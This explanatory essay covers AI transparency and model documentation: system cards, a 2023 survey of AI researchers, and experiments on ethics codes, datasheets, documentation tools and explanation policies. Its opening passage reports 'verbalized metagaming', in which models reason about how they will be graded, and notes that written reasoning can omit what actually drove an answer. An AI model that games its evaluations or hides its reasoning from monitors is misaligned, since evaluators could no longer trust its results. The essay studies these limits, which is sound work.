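OpenAI published its system card for GPT-6 Astra two days after Anthropic's September card. OpenAI's card covers some of the same concerns using a different kind of evidence. OpenAI uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for cases in which a model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer, includes reasoning about how it will be graded.

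Reading a model's written reasoning takes fewer resources than decoding its activations, and a reviewer can judge it without special tools. But a model may leave out what influenced its answer. In the emotional support conversation at Anthropic, the possibility of a test appeared only briefly in the written reasoning, long after the decoded activations had suggested it. OpenAI warns that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable, partly because monitoring has limitations.

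A card based on written reasoning doesn't tell readers whether OpenAI's researchers also examined the model's internal state. In 2025, Amodei proposed requiring companies to disclose how they use interpretability before release, partly so that outsiders could see who was behaving more responsibly. A standard statement, even just "we did not use it", would let outsiders make that comparison. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian institute Simula, compares the transparency and verifiability of Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's cards, but it assesses only the reporting and does not test the models.

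### What researchers expected by 2028

Most AI researchers did not expect models to become understandable to their users soon. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 survey of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. The survey asked some of them whether, for typical state-of-the-art systems in 2028, it would be "possible for users to know the true reasons" for a particular choice. The researchers defined this as the AI correctly explaining its internal decision-making in a way humans can understand, whether or not the decision was right.

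Respondents had five possible answers:

- Very unlikely (less than 10%)
- Unlikely (10–40%)
- Even odds (40–60%)
- Likely (60–90%)
- Very likely (more than 90%)

Only about 20% chose one of the last two options. Attaching probabilities to the answers was a good decision, because "likely" means different things to different people. The answers don't measure how much respondents value explanations, since someone who considers explanations extremely important could still choose "very unlikely".

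The question sets a different standard from Anthropic's goal for 2027. If specialists at Anthropic could find most serious flaws in a model that a bank uses to assess loans, the company would have met its goal, but an applicant might still be unable to learn the true reason for a refusal. The reverse is harder to imagine, since many flaws would be easy to find in a system that always explained its decisions correctly. The researchers' pessimism about 2028 therefore doesn't imply that Anthropic will miss its target. Their answers also predate most of the research described here, including the discovery of millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, so the researchers might answer differently now.

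The survey sampled published authors, some of whom probably worked at the leading laboratories, but its published results don't report any laboratory's staff separately. No other public survey appears to do so. A useful survey would ask engineers at these laboratories how important interpretability is to them, how much of their working time they spend on it, and whether a finding has ever changed a model they were about to release. It would also need to protect their anonymity, since an engineer at a company with only a few dozen people in this field could be easy to identify.

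## Experiments on changing what developers do

Surveys and interviews can't easily show whether a policy changes what developers do. If a bank adopts a documentation policy and its model cards improve, the policy may have caused the improvement, or a new manager who cared about documentation may have brought about both. In an experiment, researchers give a rule, tool or prompt to some developers at random and compare their work with that of the others. Such evidence is scarce. Deng and colleagues found only two controlled experiments in their review, although they excluded studies with no industry participants and so would have missed experiments only on students.

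### Reading a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, publishes a code of ethics meant as a basis for decisions. In *Does ACM’s Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code changes decisions. They asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. They told a random half that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards, and the other half that it rested on the ACM code. The second group also saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text.

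Everyone then responded to 11 scenarios, most based on dilemmas that developers had posted online. For each one, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The code made no significant difference to students' or professionals' answers in any scenario. The result was the same when the researchers left out two students who had barely looked at the page with the code.

The study could have missed a modest effect. In a scenario about the responsibility to report, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the more popular action, compared with 59% of those who didn't. Among students, the figures were 79% and 68%. Gaps of this size can easily arise by chance in groups this small, but they could also reflect a real effect. The comparison group had also just read that the company valued ethics, so the experiment shows that a written code adds little to a general appeal, but not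 what happens without any appeal. It also measured what people said they would do, not what they did.

None of the scenarios involved documenting or explaining a model. The closest ones concerned honesty to a customer, the responsibility to report, and software that evades a test, as Volkswagen's did to hide diesel emissions from regulators. Twelve students were willing to write the test-evading software, and none of them were among the 19 who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from such stories than from principles. But they didn't randomly assign which students knew the story, and students who follow the news may differ in other ways.

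Of the 105 professionals, 42 were willing to write the software and 100 said that ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important for success in an organisation, so at least 37 gave both answers (42 + 100 − 105). A code of ethics may have little effect on people who already agree with it in general but don't apply it to a particular decision.

### Reading a datasheet

Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether a document about the data works better. Boyd asked 23 people who worked with machine learning, eight of them students, to plan a camera system that would recognise repeat thieves and detect suspicious behaviour in a chain of jewellery shops. Each person received 171 photographs of faces as a sample of the training data. About 89% appeared to show white people and 71% men, so a model trained on them would probably make more mistakes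 with the faces of women and people who aren't white.

Eleven people, chosen at random, also received a datasheet. Participants worked for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud, and Boyd recorded when they first raised an ethical problem. An interview followed, and its last question was directly about ethical or legal issues.

| When they first raised a problem | With datasheet | Without datasheet |
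|---|---|---|
| While working, without a prompt | 7 | 4 |
| In the interview, before the direct question | 1 | 3 |
| After the direct question | 2 | 5 |
| Never | 1 | 0 |

Among participants with a datasheet, 64% raised a problem without being prompted, compared with 33% of those without one. If datasheets had no effect, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 22% of the time, so the result is encouraging, but it is far from certain that datasheets made the difference.

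All but one of the 23 people eventually raised a problem, but only 11 did so before the interview. Most of them evidently knew enough to recognise a problem but lacked a reason to think about it while working. This also suggests that a survey can find more concern about ethics than developers show at work because its questions prompt them to think about ethics.

One engineer at first joked about not caring about several sections of the datasheet. The engineer then read that nobody had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs, said "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable," and began to consider problems "beyond the immediate task". A datasheet can apparently be useful even when it records that an analysis was never done.

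Boyd wrote this datasheet, however, and openly described the source of the photographs as heavily white and male. Real datasheets may be less candid. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, which may have made both groups more alert to racial bias than usual. The participants only made plans, so we don't know whether those who noticed a problem would have built a different system.

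In *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners’ Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata*, researchers asked 14 practitioners at a large technology company to answer datasheet questions themselves. They found that current approaches to documenting data were largely improvised and short-sighted. The practitioners wanted documentation that they could adapt to their own situation and fit into their existing work.

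### Prompts beside the code

Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2022), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, built DocML, a tool of this kind. It works inside the notebooks where many data scientists write and run code. A panel beside the code lists the sections of a model card, with descriptions and links to good examples. It connects sections to the code they describe and warns users about empty sections when they export the card.

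The researchers randomly assigned eight of 16 people to use DocML. All 16 had shared at least one model before. Both groups learned about model cards, then received a card with missing sections and three errors. They had about 20 minutes to choose a model and complete its card, and another 20 to develop a new model and update the documentation.

Three of the eight people with DocML added ethical considerations, such as the model's use of race and ethnicity, while nobody in the other group did. But a technical fault kept one of the three from using DocML until the end of the second task, so the tool may not have prompted what that person wrote. Even counting all three, chance would produce a gap this large about 20% of the time.

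DocML did not make the cards more accurate. The eight people with the tool corrected nine of a possible 24 errors, and the eight without it corrected ten. DocML was more useful for keeping documents consistent. Two of the people with it left the card and the notes in the notebook contradicting each other, compared with six of those without it.

Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that a laboratory is a poor place to study reminders, because the participants had just heard about model cards. At work, a reminder could have a larger effect on developers who had forgotten about model cards. Developers might also learn to ignore the panel, as people ignore cookie notices.

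### Letting AI write the card

A language model can draft a whole model card, which saves more effort than a prompt. In *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026) gave a language model the papers and technical files for 48 models on Hugging Face and compared its drafts with the existing cards. Twenty-six of the drafts were entirely correct. The others typically had one inaccurate section, often because a citation didn't support the text or the language model had speculated. The drafts differed most from the existing cards in sections that require judgement, such as caveats and recommendations.

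These models were unusually easy to document, because Toma and colleagues started with the site's 1,000 most popular models and kept only those with long English cards. The quality of the drafts also depended heavily on whether a model had an accompanying paper, which many less popular models probably lack. On the other hand, a companion tool that rearranges existing cards used Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, an early-2025 model, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes at both drafting and rearranging. Even a better model can't supply results for tests that nobody ran. If the bank has never measured its error rates by age group, an AI-written card can only leave them out or invent them.

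Automation could also remove the part of documentation that changes developers' behaviour. The engineer in Boyd's experiment became uncomfortable after reading a question, and DocML's panel works by showing people questions. Gebru and colleagues opposed automating datasheets for this reason. A developer who approves a plausible draft may never consider such questions, though one who saves a day of writing may use it to test the model. Toma and colleagues evaluated the text, not the developers, so their study can't show which is more likely. Researchers could find out by giving some developers an AI draft and others a blank template, then counting the errors each group missed and the tests it ran.

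In *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (2025), a study of model card layout, 23 practitioners and researchers compared versions of documentation by how quickly they could understand them and which they would rather consult. The study did not test the new layout in live use or examine whether developers would fill it in more honestly.

### Policies, with and without a grade

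A company can also tell its developers what an explanation must contain, but such a policy is hard to write. In *Regulating Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (Nahar, Rowlett and colleagues, 2024), a sociology student spent seven weeks drafting policies while a computer science student tried to comply with them and often looked for loopholes. An early draft required plain-language statements about an AI tool, and the engineering side didn't know what to write except that the tool used a model and what the model was called. By the seventh week, the draft asked for specific content, such as an example of when not to rely on the tool. Both sides were more satisfied with the later drafts, but the exercise had no comparison group and didn't test whether other developers would write better explanations under these policies.

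Several of the same researchers ran that test on a much larger scale. *Policy alone is probably not the solution* (Nahar, Abba Omar and colleagues, 2025) analysed the coursework of 194 graduate students, 63% of whom had some experience as data scientists. The students had to explain a hypothetical device that screens photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. They had about eight hours to write general information about the device and an explanation of an individual result.

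In the first experiment, 124 students were each given one of six policies at random. Three were a single sentence, and the other three added a detailed list of requirements. Some policies said their purpose was to preserve people's dignity, some said it was to help people work effectively with AI, and some gave no purpose.

The differences between the policies had little effect. Students tended to report the model's accuracy whether or not their policy asked for it, and rarely named the organisation responsible for the device, although every version asked for that. An earlier report on this experiment, *The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations* (Tjaden, 2025), also found that the stated purpose had no measurable effect, but that the length of the policy affected how students engaged with certain requirements.

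The students also assessed their own compliance, and often claimed to have met requirements that they clearly had not. If the researchers had relied on a questionnaire, they would have recorded these claims as good practice.

#### What grading changed

In the next semester, the researchers gave 70 students the detailed policy and graded them on whether they followed it. Compliance rose for almost every requirement, but only 47% of the students gave users a way to report misuse or harm, and 20% disclosed what personal data the device had used.

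The explanations remained hard for patients to understand. The researchers judged that 88% of the explanations for patients in the first experiment required knowledge of machine learning, compared with 86% in the graded class. Many students highlighted parts of the eye photograph without saying what the highlighting meant. One printed the SHAP values for the top row of pixels as a list of numbers.

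Grading was associated with one significant improvement in quality. More students connected the explanation to how people would use the device, especially in the handbook for nurses. The policy's requirements on limits and reporting harm probably helped, because a student can't meet them by describing only the model.

Almost everyone failed the requirement to write at an eighth-grade reading level, roughly that of a 13-year-old. The researchers measured this with the Flesch-Kincaid formula:

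grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

The formula can give simple sentences a high grade. One explanation that the researchers praised includes the sentence "Please seek urgent medical attention from an eye care specialist," which has ten words and 17 syllables and gets a grade of 8.4. Failing the test doesn't prove that a patient couldn't understand a text. But the students could have used the formula to shorten their sentences and replace long words, and only four explanations for patients passed.

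Nahar and colleagues used the next group to take the course as the graded class instead of assigning students at random. They point out that compliance did not rise for the one requirement they had dropped, naming the responsible organisation, which suggests that the second class was not just more diligent. But they also told this class to write for nurses and patients, while the first class chose its own audiences. Some of the improvement may have come from that instruction instead of the grades.

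The students also had no access to patients or designers, and their training had focused on technical explanation methods. A company that makes medical devices could give its developers that access and broader training. The researchers judged the explanations themselves, without testing them on patients, and acknowledge that their knowledge of the field may have made them more critical than ordinary users.

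### Appeals, tools and checks

These experiments measured different outcomes, so their effect sizes can't be used to rank the approaches. Appeals to values have the weakest support. A code of ethics had no measurable effect on what developers said they would do, and mentioning dignity had no measurable effect on work done over eight hours. A company probably gains little by telling developers that transparency is important if they already say it is.

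Prompts have more support, though only from two small trials. They seem most useful when a developer knows enough to recognise a problem but isn't thinking about it. They cost little, so a bank could reasonably try them without strong evidence. But DocML's users missed as many errors as everyone else, so someone would still have to check the facts.

Grading produced the broadest change, mostly on points that a developer could satisfy by adding a sentence or two. It had much less effect when students didn't know how to write for a patient. Stricter grading might have made them try harder, but they would still have needed training or help from someone who knew how.

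What the bank checks also matters. If it checks only whether each refusal letter contains a reason, its developers can pass by pasting in SHAP values. It could instead show draft letters to a few applicants and ask them why the bank refused the loan and what they would do next. This would take longer than checking for a reason, but a developer could not pass with a letter that only other developers understand. The students who spent seven weeks on policy drafts, and their advisers, came to regard studies with people as an important form of evidence.
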